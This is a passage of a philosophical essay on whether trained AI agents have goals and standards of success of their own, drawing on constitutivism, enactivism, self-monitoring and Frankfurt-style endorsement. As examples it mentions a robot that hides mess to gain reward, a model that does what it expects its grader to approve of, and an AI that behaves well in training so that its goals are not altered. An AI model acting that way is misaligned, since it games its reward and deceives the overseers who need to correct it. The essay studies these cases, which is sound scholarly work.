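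But truth affects the reward through the reviewers' opinions. If the reviewers believe a false answer, the second network will learn to reward it just as it would a true one. By Sober's distinction, training seems to have selected for answers that reviewers *judge* to be true. Truth still helps to cause the reward, since reviewers often approve of an answer because it is true and they know it. But anyone who says that the model's task is to tell the truth has to explain why the standard is truth rather than the reviewers' approval, which is a more direct cause of the reward.

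### The swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical replica of him, called the swampman. Davidson's friends and family couldn't tell the two apart, but the swampman has no history of selection or learning. If functions and standards come from history, then the swampman's heart has no function and his thoughts aren't true or false, which many people find absurd.

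Similarly, a fault could scramble a file that stores a neural network and, by coincidence, leave exactly the weights of the trained mouse. The resulting network would steer the mouse to the corner in every maze, even when that required a detour, but nothing in the network's past could give it a function or a goal.

Butlin accepts the parallel conclusion that the swampman would not immediately be an agent. Dretske defended the historical view with a story about a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a duplicate of his old car. The duplicate's fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Dretske argued that the gauge hasn't failed to do anything, because nobody designed it to measure fuel, even though we are tempted to call it broken. Other defenders compare functions to water. A liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition isn't water, even if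 people who know no chemistry would call it that. Similarly, something might appear to have a function but lack the history that functions require.

These replies work well for malfunction but less well for pursuit. If the accidental network got stuck in a dead end, it would be odd to say it had broken down, since it was never supposed to do anything else. But the network gets around obstacles to reach one particular place, and "it is heading for the corner" predicts its route as well as it predicts the trained mouse's. A theory on which the network pursues nothing leaves out something real about it, so pursued goals can't come from history, though other standards may.

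The mimic is a realistic case, unlike the accidental network, because developers often train one network to imitate another. If Butlin is right, two networks could behave identically even though only one has a goal, and nobody could tell which one without knowing how each was trained.

### Do trained systems only inherit their makers' purposes?

A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone designed it for that. A trained agent is also an artefact, so its only standards of success may be its makers'. Haas points out that researchers design an artificial agent's reward to communicate what they want it to achieve, whereas an animal receives no score from outside, so its rewards must come from within. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because real intelligence has to be a product of learning, which nothing artificial can be. Butlin finds this surprising,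 since Dretske had earlier discussed artificial networks that learn.

The robot that hides the mess is a problem for this objection. If it had only its makers' purposes, the only standard for its behaviour would be whether the room was clean. But training preserved its hiding of the mess because hiding earned more reward, even though its makers never wanted it to hide anything. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues that makers impose ends on a system through training, but that nothing in an artefact limits it to the functions they intended, and that an imposed end can require further means that nobody specified.

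Learning also changes who controls what the agent does. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, describes a simple game in which an attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves one step. A defender blocks the attack by moving the same way. At first, it has no set response to the arrows, but a learning rule reinforces successful blocks until the defender responds correctly. Its designers never specified how it should respond to a left arrow. Räz argues that designers gradually give up control to the agent in this way, and that the mechanism behind the agent's behaviour becomes the agent's own.

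But the designers decided that successful blocks would earn reward, so the standard was theirs, even though the defender learned its own way of meeting it. One could answer that animals are in the same position. As Butlin observes, every real learning mechanism comes from either natural selection or design, and rats don't choose to find food rewarding. If an inherited standard can't be an agent's own, then rats have no standards of their own either.

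This comparison shows that having a maker doesn't rule out having a standard of one's own, but not that trained agents have one. Training can give an agent a standard that isn't its own, as a wife's list does for a shopper. The rat and the corridor agent may also differ in a relevant way, since food keeps the rat alive and the reward does nothing for the agent.

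## Constitutive aims of action and agency

A standard that an agent gets from its training depends on the reward its developers chose. Some philosophers look for a standard that comes with acting at all, so that nobody has to choose it. Their view, *constitutivism*, is that whatever makes an event an action also sets a standard for judging it. If they are right, and if some trained systems act in the relevant sense, those systems have a success condition that their developers did not specify.

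### A standard that comes with the activity

The philosopher Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, explains the idea with chess. Someone who moves the pieces legally but makes no effort to checkmate the opponent, or at least to draw, isn't really playing chess. More generally, a kind of activity *A* has the constitutive aim *G* if:

1. every instance of *A* aims at *G*, and
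2. aiming at *G* is part of what makes something an instance of *A*.

A further principle, which Katsafanas calls *Success*, is that if X aims at *G*, then *G* is a standard of success for X and gives reasons for action. For example, if moving a rook would bring a chess player closer to checkmate, the player has a reason to move it.

Chess players usually have aims besides checkmate. A player might put off an easy win to try a new strategy or prolong the game. She could drop either aim and still be playing chess, but if she stopped caring about checkmate altogether, she would only be moving pieces around.

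People sometimes play chess to lose, for example against a small child. Katsafanas says that they are playing a more complex version of chess, in which another aim overrides the usual one. This reply makes the claim that chess players aim to win hard to refute, because one can say the same about any player who isn't trying to win. Chess at least has rules that define winning, whereas action has no such rules, and it isn't obvious what aim taking a nap, robbing a shop and flying to Chicago could all share.

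Constitutivists therefore have to start from an account of action and derive the aim from it. Katsafanas warns that the result is interesting only if the account doesn't already include the aim. For example, we could show that every driver has a reason to keep to the speed limit by defining driving as operating a vehicle while obeying traffic law, but this is a poor definition because people can drive without caring about the law.

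### Three accounts of what action aims at

David Velleman starts from Anscombe's idea that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. A woman walking to her office doesn't need to watch her feet to find out where she is going. Velleman explains this by proposing that we want to know what we are doing, and that we satisfy this desire by forming an expectation and then acting to fulfil it. If I want coffee, I would understand what I was doing if I poured a cup, but not if I poured the whole pot down the sink, so my desire to understand myself inclines me against pouring it away.

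On this account, behaviour counts as action partly because the desire for self-understanding helps to cause it. An action succeeds by this standard to the extent that the agent can make sense of it. Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, compares Velleman's agent to an improvising actor, who tries to do what makes sense for his character. The coffee-drinker who empties the pot into the sink has failed if she has no idea why she did it, even if she doesn't otherwise mind the result.

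Christine Korsgaard starts from a different idea, that an action belongs to the agent as a whole and not just to some part of her. Suppose someone wants both to go for a walk and to carry on working. She can step back from both desires, but then she needs a principle for choosing between them, such as "act on the strongest desire" or "do the honourable thing". Korsgaard argues that some principles unify a person more than others, and that only Kant's *categorical imperative*, the rule of acting only on principles that one could will as universal laws, does so completely.

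For Korsgaard, to act is to make oneself into a unified agent, a process she calls *self-constitution*. The agent must be autonomous, so that no outside cause determines what they do, and effective, so that they make a difference to the world. Behaviour falls short as action if it leaves the agent divided against themselves, or if something other than the agent is responsible for it.

Katsafanas's own account has two constitutive aims, one of which is *agential activity*. An agent has it if she approves of what she is doing and would still approve if she knew more about the motives behind it. Someone who deliberately snubs an acquaintance may meet this condition, but someone who avoids the acquaintance because of an anxiety she hasn't noticed may not, because she might stop approving once she noticed the anxiety.

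The other aim, which Katsafanas takes from Nietzsche, is to meet resistance and overcome it. He argues that drives such as the sex drive are directed at a kind of activity, and that no particular object satisfies them for good. People moved by drives therefore keep looking for new objects, and with them new obstacles. A writer, for example, wants to finish a chapter but also wants to overcome difficulty in writing it, so by this standard she partly fails if she finishes it without any.

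Another, much thinner form of constitutivism starts from the idea that to act is to bring something about. It derives only the *instrumental principle*, which says that agents should take the necessary means to their ends. An agent fails by this standard if it has an end, knows what it has to do to achieve it, and doesn't do it.

### How an action can fail

Using the same feature to define actions and to judge them creates a problem. If something must meet the standard to count as an action, then every action meets it, and nobody can act badly.

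Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, argues that Korsgaard can't avoid this problem. Korsgaard follows Aristotle, who thought that the ability to chop makes something an axe and also makes it a good one. This implies that an axe that can't chop isn't an axe, and Aristotle accepted that a blind man's eyes are eyes in name only. Similarly, on Korsgaard's view, behaviour that does nothing to unify the agent isn't an action, so it can't be a bad action.

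Korsgaard answers that being an action is a matter of degree, so an action can unify its agent badly. Katsafanas accepts this kind of answer, but Silverstein thinks it is inadequate because it implies that the worse an action is, the less it counts as an action, and so the less the standard for actions applies to it. It also implies that no action could be completely bad, though a belief can be completely false and still be a belief.

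Velleman avoids the problem by distinguishing between aiming at something and achieving it. A chess player who loses has still played chess. Likewise, behaviour can be an action because the agent was trying to make sense of herself, and a bad action because she failed. This works only for aims that an agent can have but fail to achieve. Velleman once suggested that the constitutive aim of action was autonomy, but gave that up when it became clear that every autonomous action would then be a success.

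Another way to explain how a thing can fail is to say that its function comes from outside it. A house with no roof can still be for giving shelter if its builder intended it to be, so we can call it a defective house. This account doesn't supply a standard for trained agents that is independent of their makers' purposes, because it takes the standard from the maker's intention.

Katsafanas also objects to Velleman that a person can want to know about quantum physics and be satisfied with a popular book. So even if every action aims at some self-understanding, this doesn't support Velleman's claim that an action is better the more self-understanding it produces. Katsafanas considers this a severe problem, and he argues that both Velleman and Korsgaard solve it only by switching to a richer notion of action halfway through their arguments.

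An aim at *some* self-understanding sets a threshold for success but doesn't rank the actions that meet it. A reward function has the opposite problem, because it ranks outcomes without setting a threshold.

### Having an aim and having a reason

If I throw a ball of paper at the bin, I succeed if it lands in the bin and fail if it misses. Silverstein points out that this follows from the meaning of "success". It doesn't establish whether I had any reason to throw the paper. Similarly, someone can call arsenic a good poison without recommending its use.

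Katsafanas's principle, that aims give reasons, is stronger than this. He considers a terrorist whose aim would seem to give him a reason to plant a bomb. Some philosophers say it gives him no reason, because he has no reason to be a terrorist. Others say rationality requires only that he either give up the aim or take the means to it, and that he should give it up. Katsafanas replies that constitutivists can accept the second view. If nobody who acts can give up the constitutive aim of action, the only way to be rational is to take the means to it.

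Silverstein thinks that any such principle begs the question, because constitutivists are supposed to explain where reasons come from without assuming that we have reason to pursue our aims. He proposes instead that reasons for action are simply the considerations that count in successful practical reasoning. The aim of action is also the aim of practical reasoning, so it determines which considerations count.

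Whether a trained agent has a success condition doesn't depend on this dispute. If the agent has an aim, something counts as achieving it, even if neither the agent nor anyone else has a reason to want it achieved. The dispute matters to the stronger claim that the success condition has authority over the agent, rather than only describing what the agent is trying to do.

### Why be an agent?

Suppose that two people are moving their rooks diagonally. Someone tells them that this isn't chess, and they reply that they are playing *shmess*, which is just like chess except for the rule about rooks. The rules of chess give them no reason to stop. Katsafanas uses this example to introduce an objection that David Enoch made in 2006, which one can set out in steps:

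1. Suppose that action has a constitutive aim, such as self-understanding.
2. Something could be as much like an agent as possible but lack that aim. Enoch calls it a *shmagent*, and what it does *shmaction*.
3. The aim of an activity gives people reasons only if they have a reason to take part in the activity. The aim of checkmate gives no reason to someone who is using the chess pieces as paperweights.
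4. So the aim of action gives reasons only to those who have a reason to be agents and not shmagents.
5. The aim can't supply that reason, because whether it supplies any reasons is the point in dispute. If the reason comes from somewhere else, then constitutivism hasn't explained where reasons ultimately come from.

The usual reply rejects the comparison with games. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) contrasts the norms of a game, which bind only people with a good enough reason to play, with the norms of rationality and morality, which bind agents whatever they want. He argues that agency differs from games because we can't step outside it. Someone who stops playing chess can still decide what to do next, but anyone who decides anything, or even weighs reasons for being an agent, is already acting as one.

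Velleman defends his own account in a similar way. He says that someone who asks why we should aim at self-understanding is asking for self-understanding, and so already has that aim.

Katsafanas thinks the reply works only if "action" just means intentional activity. In that case, an intentional activity that isn't an action is a contradiction, so there can be no shmaction. But if the constitutivist means something more, such as movement that the categorical imperative governs, people can decline to do that and still act intentionally.

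Enoch replied in 2011 that it makes no difference whether agency is inescapable. He thinks "you can't help doing this, so you should" is as bad an argument as "you do this, so you should". He also imagined a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that nobody should write philosophy papers. She is inconsistent, but if her argument is sound, it is still a problem for others who write them. So if constitutivists need a reason to be an agent, showing that nobody can coherently ask for one doesn't help them.

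According to Katsafanas, Enoch overlooks the difference between doing something and aiming at it. Tripping on the pavement by accident has no standard of success, but an actor who trips on purpose can succeed or fail at it. On this view the aim gives the reason, and the fact that the aim is inescapable explains only why everyone has that reason. The view implies that an alcoholic who aims to have another drink has a reason to drink, though other reasons may outweigh it. Readers who find that implausible will reject the Success principle, on which the reply depends.

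Other defenders of constitutivism deny that their view requires a reason to be an agent. The particles in a billiard ball don't have to be round for the ball to be round, and facts about agency might likewise give rise to reasons without any prior reason behind them. This is a fair reply to the third step, at least as it applies to agency, but constitutivists must still explain how facts about agency give rise to reasons. Enoch's objection is strongest against those who think an aim has authority simply because it is inescapable, and it doesn't show that agents lack the aim.

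*Constitutivism's Plight* distinguishes four kinds of inescapability (psychological, further factor, standpoint and plight) and tests each by whether it could explain the force of a norm. A norm with force shouldn't change when the agent's desires change. The agent must also be able to follow it, able to fail, and open to criticism for failing. Only a version of plight inescapability appears to explain all of this. The fact that an agent can't give up an aim is therefore not enough to explain a norm's force. This matters for machines because a network with frozen weights can't give up any of its aims.

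### Is reward a constitutive aim?

Velleman, Korsgaard and Katsafanas developed their accounts for human action, so applying them to trained systems goes beyond what they claim. Reward is the obvious candidate for a constitutive aim of these systems, since it seems true by definition that a reinforcement learner tries to maximize reward, just as a chess player tries to win.

This is true of the *learning process*. Under REINFORCE, reaching the coin after a step right from cell 4 raised the probability of that step from 50% to 60%. If a programmer mistakenly puts a minus sign in front of the update, the same success lowers the probability to 40%, and the agent gradually learns to avoid the coin. This process is reinforcement learning for the opposite reward rather than the original one, much as playing to lose is a variant of chess.

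A learning process can also have this aim and fail to achieve it. Suppose the corridor agent starts by stepping left 99% of the time in every cell, and each attempt ends after ten steps. Starting from cell 4, it will reach the coin in cell 7 about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt has a return of 0 and leaves the weights unchanged. After a thousand attempts, the agent will probably be no better than when it started. The process is still reinforcement learning even though it is unsuccessful, so the problem of bad action doesn't arise.

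As Silverstein explains, the aim Velleman has in mind is a fact about the mechanisms that cause and control behaviour. An update rule has no desires, but that doesn't show that it has no aim, because it is a mechanism that controls how the policy changes according to reward. It does lack all the other features that Velleman attributes to an agent.

Reward is not a constitutive aim of the *trained policy* under Katsafanas's definition. That would require every policy to aim at reward, and aiming at reward to be part of what makes something a policy. Neither is true, because someone could fill in a table of moves for the corridor by tossing a coin for each cell, and the table would be a policy even though it aimed at nothing.

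A *trained* policy needn't aim at reward just because a process with that aim produced it, since the product of an activity needn't share the activity's aim. For example, someone may breed racehorses for prize money without the horses having that aim. Butlin does say that a frozen agent has the goal of getting more reward, but he bases this on what its learning was for, not on what any policy must aim at.

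This distinction also explains why the textbook can describe maximising reward as the agent's sole objective. Sutton and Barto's agent both learns and makes decisions, so it includes the update rule as well as the policy, and together these have reward as a constitutive aim. When developers freeze the policy and deploy it, they leave out the update rule, which gave the combined system that aim.

Some trained policies may still aim at reward. The late snapshot of o3 seemed to do what it believed its grader would approve of. But the early snapshot was much less inclined to do this, and it was just as much a language model. An aim isn't constitutive if a system can lack it and still be the same kind of system, though the aim may be real and important, as a chess player's wish to enjoy the game can be.

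A defender of reward could change the definition so that nothing counts as a reinforcement learning agent unless it chooses its actions for the sake of reward. It would then follow that all such agents aim at reward, just as it followed that all drivers have a reason to obey the speed limit. But the mouse that runs to the corner would probably not be an agent in this sense. It would be a shmagent, and its ability to find its way through mazes would not change.

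### Could a trained system meet the conditions for action?

If reward isn't the constitutive aim of trained policies, they might still have one of the aims that philosophers attribute to action as such. Whether they do depends heavily on how much a given account of action requires.

The mouse plausibly meets the thinnest account. It gets itself to the corner, and it takes whatever turns are necessary. If it went round in circles in a maze it could solve, it would fail to take the means to its end. Nobody wrote this standard into its reward. But the standard adds little, because saying that the mouse should take the means to its goal is hardly different from saying that it has a goal.

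Velleman's account requires much more. An agent must have some expectation of what it is about to do, and must tend to act in ways it would understand. The mouse has no use for either in its task, since it can get to the corner without predicting its own moves.

A system built on a language model may write "I'll run the tests next" and then run them. The sentence becomes part of its input and makes running the tests more likely, which is at least similar to a self-fulfilling expectation. Developers could check this by finding a point where two next steps would be equally useful, editing the system's written plan to name one or the other, and seeing whether the system follows it.

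If it followed the edited plan, that would show that its expectations guide what it does, but not that it wants to understand itself. It might follow the plan only because, in the text it learned from, people who announce that they will do something usually do it. A harder test would be to insert a step that makes no sense, such as deleting the file that the system has just spent an hour writing. A system that was trying to make sense of its own behaviour should stop and question the step. (A system that cared only about finishing the task might do the same, so developers would also need cases where the senseless step does no harm.)

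Training on text might even encourage something like the aim of Velleman's agent, which is to make sense to itself. To predict what a character will say next, a network has to learn what would make sense for that character, as the improvising actor does. But the network learns to produce behaviour that makes sense to a reader, and it could become very good at this without trying to make sense to itself.

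Korsgaard's account is the most demanding because it requires an agent to step back from its attractions and adopt a principle for choosing between them. One of Brown and Young's maze agents, trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses, is attracted to several colours and shapes, and where it goes depends on which attraction is strongest. The principle "act on the strongest desire" describes its choices well, but the agent doesn't step back and adopt that principle, so in Quine's terms the principle fits its behaviour without guiding it. Language models can write about competing considerations and state a principle for choosing between them, but what they write may not determine their choice. It is also unclear what would be unified when many agents run on the same model.

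Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, suggest that AI systems fall short partly because they follow what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the *standard model*, in which people specify the objectives and the machine finds efficient ways to achieve them. Russell wants machines to be uncertain about people's objectives and to try to learn them. Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement but doesn't go far enough, because people sometimes want things that aren't good. They argue that machines should be able to reason about which ends are worth having. They don't claim that such machines would be autonomous in Kant's sense, which requires a freedom that machines lack and may never have.

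A machine that could revise its ends for good reasons would be closer to Korsgaard's agent than one that only looks for means. But Wright and Sparks propose a way to design machines, and their proposal provides no evidence about what existing training produces.

Katsafanas's aim of overcoming resistance fits trained agents worst. Discounting penalises delay, so it encourages agents to avoid obstacles. Developers could give extra reward for difficult tasks, but then the aim would come from the developers. Katsafanas derives the aim from the way human drives work, so his argument would not apply to an agent without drives. The aim may therefore be constitutive of human action but not of action in general. His condition of stable approval raises the separate question of whether an agent's approval of its motives would make them its own.

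### Agents that somebody chose to build

The developers of an AI system can ask whether it should be an agent, even though people can't step outside agency to ask this about themselves. Developers can build a calculator, a network that sorts pictures, or a system that pursues a goal without trying to understand itself. For them, "why an agent and not a shmagent?" is an ordinary design question, which they can answer by considering cost, safety and usefulness.

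This doesn't make agency optional for the system they build. Parents can choose whether to have a child, but the child can't use this to escape the demands of being a person. If a trained system really did weigh reasons and decide what to do, it would be using its agency to ask why it should be an agent, just as a human would. Ferrero's reply would therefore apply to it as much as to us, with the same weakness that Enoch points out.

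Trained systems do pose a different problem for constitutivism. The mouse looks like a real example of a shmagent, a figure invented for the sake of argument. It reaches its goal flexibly and apparently has no aim of understanding itself. Velleman could say that the mouse doesn't act, because its behaviour isn't intentional in his sense. His standard would then apply only to a richer kind of agency, which a system can lack while still pursuing goals competently. Or he could accept that the mouse acts, but then self-understanding isn't an aim of every action. Either way, the mouse doesn't fall short by failing to understand itself.

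Developers can also remove an aim. If they retrained a self-understanding system until it no longer aimed to behave in ways it could understand, it might stop being an agent by Velleman's standard. People also stop acting when they fall asleep, but they become agents again when they wake, whereas the retrained system might go on working for years without being an agent. The constitutive aim would have bound the system only while its developers kept it an agent.

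### How much a shared standard would settle

If a trained system meets the conditions for action, it is subject to a standard that its developers never wrote down and may not have thought of. Even if they left self-understanding out of the reward function, an action that the system couldn't make sense of would still be a failure.

The standard would be the same for every agent, though, and it might matter little. Katsafanas notes in *Constitutivism* that the reasons it gives could be so weak that other reasons always override them. Every chess player aims at checkmate, but one who cares mostly about having fun may still make moves that put it at risk.

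Constitutivists disagree about how much more they can derive. Korsgaard hopes to derive most of modern morality from the aim of unity, while Velleman claims only that the aim of self-understanding favours morality without guaranteeing it. Walden doubts that obligations to other people follow from either aim, because it seems that an agent could be unified, or understand itself, alone.

He reconstructs Korsgaard's attempt to close this gap as follows. When two people deliberate together, each has to treat the other's reasons as reasons, and so has to respect the other's humanity. Even a loner has to deliberate this way with his future self. But the loner can't restrict his respect to himself or a few friends, because we make a self by acting, so the boundaries of the group aren't fixed before he acts. Therefore he has to respect everyone.

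Walden objects that boundaries can be good enough without being fixed. Two settlers on an open prairie, each with a half-built house, know which house is whose. The lack of a sharp boundary also doesn't establish the conclusion, just as the lack of an exact number of hairs at which baldness begins doesn't make everyone bald. If he is right, an artificial agent could meet Korsgaard's standard without caring about anyone else.

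These standards reveal even less about an agent's particular goals. We could know that a system aims to understand itself without knowing whether it is after the coin or the wall, or whether it wants a clean room or one that only looks clean. By Velleman's standard, a robot that hides rubbish under a rug fails if it doesn't know why it is doing so, and succeeds if it knows it is doing so to get a high score.

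## What would make a standard the agent's own

A robot that learns to hide rubbish under a rug has picked up an aim that its developers never wanted. Saying that the robot has "a goal of its own" can mean three different things, and examples like this one support only some of them.

### Three meanings of "own"

A standard can be an agent's own in *content*, in that it differs from what the developers wanted. Reaching the corner is the mouse's own standard in this sense, because the developers wanted it to reach the cheese.

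A standard can also be an agent's own in *location*, when something inside the agent tracks the standard and uses it to correct the agent's behaviour. For example, a shopper chooses what to buy using the list in his pocket, not one held by a stranger at the door.

Finally, a standard can have *authority* for the agent, meaning that falling short of it gives the agent a reason to do better and doesn't just disappoint whoever is judging.

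Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, but its sensor reads 3 degrees too low, so it holds the room at 23. The standard of 23 degrees is the thermostat's own in content, because nobody chose it, and in location, because the fault that produces it is inside the thermostat. Yet nobody would say that the thermostat has a reason to defend 23 degrees, and its owner would repair the fault.

A standard can also have authority for an agent when its content is the same as a standard someone else set. A nurse may hold herself to exactly the hand-washing rules her hospital wrote, and reproach herself when she forgets. So the experiments on goal misgeneralisation leave open whether an agent's goal has authority for the agent. Philosophers have proposed several conditions that might give it that authority.

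### Needing to keep oneself going

A living cell has to keep rebuilding itself, or it falls apart. *Enactivists*, who explain minds through the activity of living bodies, think that success and failure begin here. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), define an agent as a self-sustaining organisation that regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. The argument for connecting agency with self-maintenance runs roughly as follows:

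1. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings.
2. If an observer has to draw the boundary, something must also make the observer a distinct thing. If that takes another observer, the explanation never ends.
3. So an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does.
4. A system that has to work to go on existing can do well or badly whether or not anyone is watching, because some exchanges sustain it and others destroy it.

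Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes the resulting standards as norms of viability, set by a system's own conditions of existence. An ordinary robot has no such norms. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, people call a robot an agent because its parts are joined together and it does something its designer finds useful.

The regress in the second step shows only that some things must mark themselves off, while the argument needs this to be true of every agent. The regress stops as soon as it reaches one thing that marks itself off, such as a human observer.

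In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to language models. They conclude that a language model is not the product of its own activity, is not directly affected by that activity, and generates no norms or goals of its own. They call it a "library-that-talks", which can carry out tasks that have a purpose without having that purpose itself.

Some machines do look after themselves. The recycling robot goes back to its charger because its developers penalised it for running flat. But if its battery does run out, someone can recharge it a month later and it will work as before, whereas a cell that stops working soon decays. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine. They suggest that it might concern battery charge, intact hardware or learned skills. (Sutton is one of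 the authors of the reinforcement learning textbook.)

An AI system that behaves well during training so that training won't alter its goals comes closer to having a standard of its own, because it regulates its behaviour to preserve part of itself. But if it does this for the sake of goals it already has, self-preservation is only a means to those goals, whereas enactivists require the goals to arise from the need to survive.

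A more serious objection is that survival often isn't the standard that matters to an agent. A hunger striker who gives in and eats helps keep herself alive but fails by the standard she cares about. Enactivists can reply that organisms maintain more than their bodies. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, so what a person maintains might be a habit or a way of life.

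This reply helps with the hunger striker but creates a new problem, because bad habits keep themselves going too. Each cigarette strengthens the craving for the next. If self-maintenance were enough to make a standard authoritative, the craving would be authoritative even for a smoker who is desperate to stop.

### Catching one's own mistakes

Perhaps a standard belongs to whatever enforces it. The philosopher John Haugeland developed a version of this idea in 1990, and *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency* (Winning, 2019) builds on it. Haugeland imagined a community of creatures that encourage one another to behave alike and discourage anything different. Even if nobody had ever written down the rules of chess, there could still be a wrong way to move the king, as long as players consistently recognised the king and objected to the same moves. The creatures only need to sort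 behaviour into kinds and respond to each kind in a fixed way, which doesn't require thought or language.

Winning adapts this to a factory where inspector robots roam among worker robots and send faulty ones for repair. The inspectors' pattern of acceptance and rejection determines what counts as a fault in that factory. It would do so even if the factory had formed by chance, so this standard, unlike a selected-effect function, doesn't depend on history.

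Living cells have similar monitors, proteins that detect when too many other proteins have misfolded. The cell may then make more of the molecules that help with folding, or slow down protein production. If the damage is bad enough, the cell destroys itself. A system can therefore enforce a standard even when doing so destroys it, so self-monitoring does not always serve self-maintenance.

Winning denies that simple negative feedback is enough to give a system a standard of its own. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating at 19, but nothing in it determines whether 19 degrees counts as a malfunction or part of normal operation. Inspectors at the factory settle this by either sending a worker to repair the thermostat or leaving it alone.

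Suppose an actor-critic agent is in cell 5 of the corridor, the coin is in cell 7, and the critic has learned the correct values. If the agent steps back to cell 4, the temporal-difference error is about −0.17, and the algorithm makes that step less likely in future. If it steps forward to cell 6, the error is 0. The environment gives a reward of 0 for both steps, so only the critic's values mark the step back as a mistake.

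Suppose the developers move the coin to cell 1 and stop the critic from learning. If the critic's output depends only on the agent's position, it will score a step from cell 4 towards the coin as a mistake, with an error of about −0.15. This standard is the system's own in content, because it conflicts with the specified reward, and in location, because it operates inside the system.

It is harder to say that the critic's standard has authority. If the critic can still learn, reaching the coin will change its estimates, so the reward overrides the critic when they conflict. Developers can also deploy the agent without its critic, which would remove the standard but leave the agent's behavior unchanged.

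Rafiee and Sutton separate the question of whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether its criteria come from the system or from outside. A network that learns from labelled examples neither evaluates itself nor sets its own criteria, because people supply the labels and judge the results. A control system evaluates itself from moment to moment, but against a target that someone else set. A reinforcement learner can judge a whole course of action by its results, though its criteria still come from the reward function.

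Developers can also reward an agent for improving its own predictions, a form of *intrinsic motivation*. Rafiee and Sutton regard this as a step towards criteria of the agent's own, but not as the full autonomy enactivists have in mind. The developers, after all, chose to reward better predictions.

Their conclusion about reinforcement learning applies to the learning process but not to every trained policy, since the mouse headed for the corner even though no reward function specified that.

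They also claim that language models cannot evaluate their own outputs without outside signals. That seems to set too strict a test for self-evaluation. A model that runs the program it has written, reads the error message and fixes the fault is using an outside signal to evaluate its own work, just as a cook uses a thermometer to evaluate her own cooking.

Self-monitoring doesn't provide a reason to care about the standard. Haugeland accepts that creatures could enforce norms that benefit nobody, because the mechanism enforces norms regardless of their merits. Winning likewise doesn't claim that the inspectors' standard is the best one for the factory. Self-monitoring is therefore a good account of where a standard is located, but something else has to explain its authority.

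### Standing behind one's ends

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug, but he also wants this desire not to move him to act. Frankfurt argued that the second desire is the addict's own in a way that the craving is not. He used the word *wanton* for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it. Brown and Young's maze agents seem to be wantons, since they follow their strongest attraction.

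Christine Korsgaard thinks that people govern themselves by asking whether the possible grounds for an action are good reasons, and then acting accordingly, as Fleig-Goldstein (2026) explains in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung draws on the same tradition to explain when a system's reasons are its own. He thinks it is enough for the system to have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in less sophisticated ways.

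The obvious objection to Frankfurt is that a desire about a desire is just another desire. The addict might regret his wish to be free of the craving, and then regret that regret, and it isn't clear why any of these attitudes should count as what he really wants. Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop when a person is satisfied with his desires and has no wish to change them. On Korsgaard's approach, it stops when the person has considered the objections and found no good reason to change her mind. The standard she settles on can be her own even if it is mistaken.

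A language model can easily write "I endorse honesty", so the sentence alone is weak evidence that honesty is the model's own standard. Fleig-Goldstein therefore looks for a test based on behaviour. Following Akeel Bilgrami, he distinguishes a commitment from a disposition. Someone may be disposed to get hooked on social media without thinking that she ought to. A person with a commitment is ready to criticise herself for falling short and to try to do better.

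Fleig-Goldstein proposes testing whether a system keeps doing as well as its resources allow when those resources change. Suppose a chess program that can look five moves ahead relies on a certain rule of thumb. If its developers let it look fifty moves ahead, the rule may no longer be the best one, in which case the program should drop it. He calls this capacity *meta-reflection*, and claims that having it in relation to some end is necessary and sufficient for being committed to that end.

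Such a commitment can be stronger or weaker. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry and there is nothing else, or when it would be rude to refuse. Another would eat it only if she were starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. Fleig-Goldstein counts one person as more committed than another if everything that would break the first person's commitment would also break the second's, but not the reverse. Two vegans who would eat meat under entirely different conditions can't be ranked this way.

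He can also distinguish weakness from a deliberate exception. Suppose two castaways eat meat. One thinks she is wrong to do so, while the other has a principle against eating meat that always allowed for emergencies. More willpower might stop the first castaway, but it would make no difference to the second.

Frankfurt's addict is a problem for this test. When his supplier disappears he finds another, and when his money runs out he thinks of a new way to get more. He adapts well to changing resources, so by this test he is committed to getting the drug. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that stronger willpower would end the pursuit, so the commitment has a limit. But that still makes the addict committed up to a point, and he isn't committed to the drug at all. The test is a good measure of how persistently and flexibly a system pursues an end, but it leaves out the self-criticism that distinguished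 commitment from disposition.

Developers could test whether a system can revise its own goals by showing it that one of them prevents it from achieving others, then letting it choose the examples for its next round of training. A system that can revise its goals should choose examples that would change the conflicting one, and its explanation for the choice should predict how it behaves elsewhere. The developers would need to repeat the test while varying what the system believes the grader wants, because a reward-seeker would choose whatever examples it expected the grader to approve of.

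### Norms that are not for sale

Many people would not harm a child for any amount of money. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, makes norms of this kind a condition of agency, and argues that no system built on optimisation can have them. The main target is language models that developers trained with human feedback. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent that norms govern must have boundaries that no gain can outweigh, and an alarm that halts its activity when one of them is under threat.
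2. Training with human feedback combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single number, so everything has its price.
3. Maximising that number fully determines every internal step and every output of the trained system, so nothing is left over to halt it.
4. Therefore norms cannot govern such a system, however capable it becomes.

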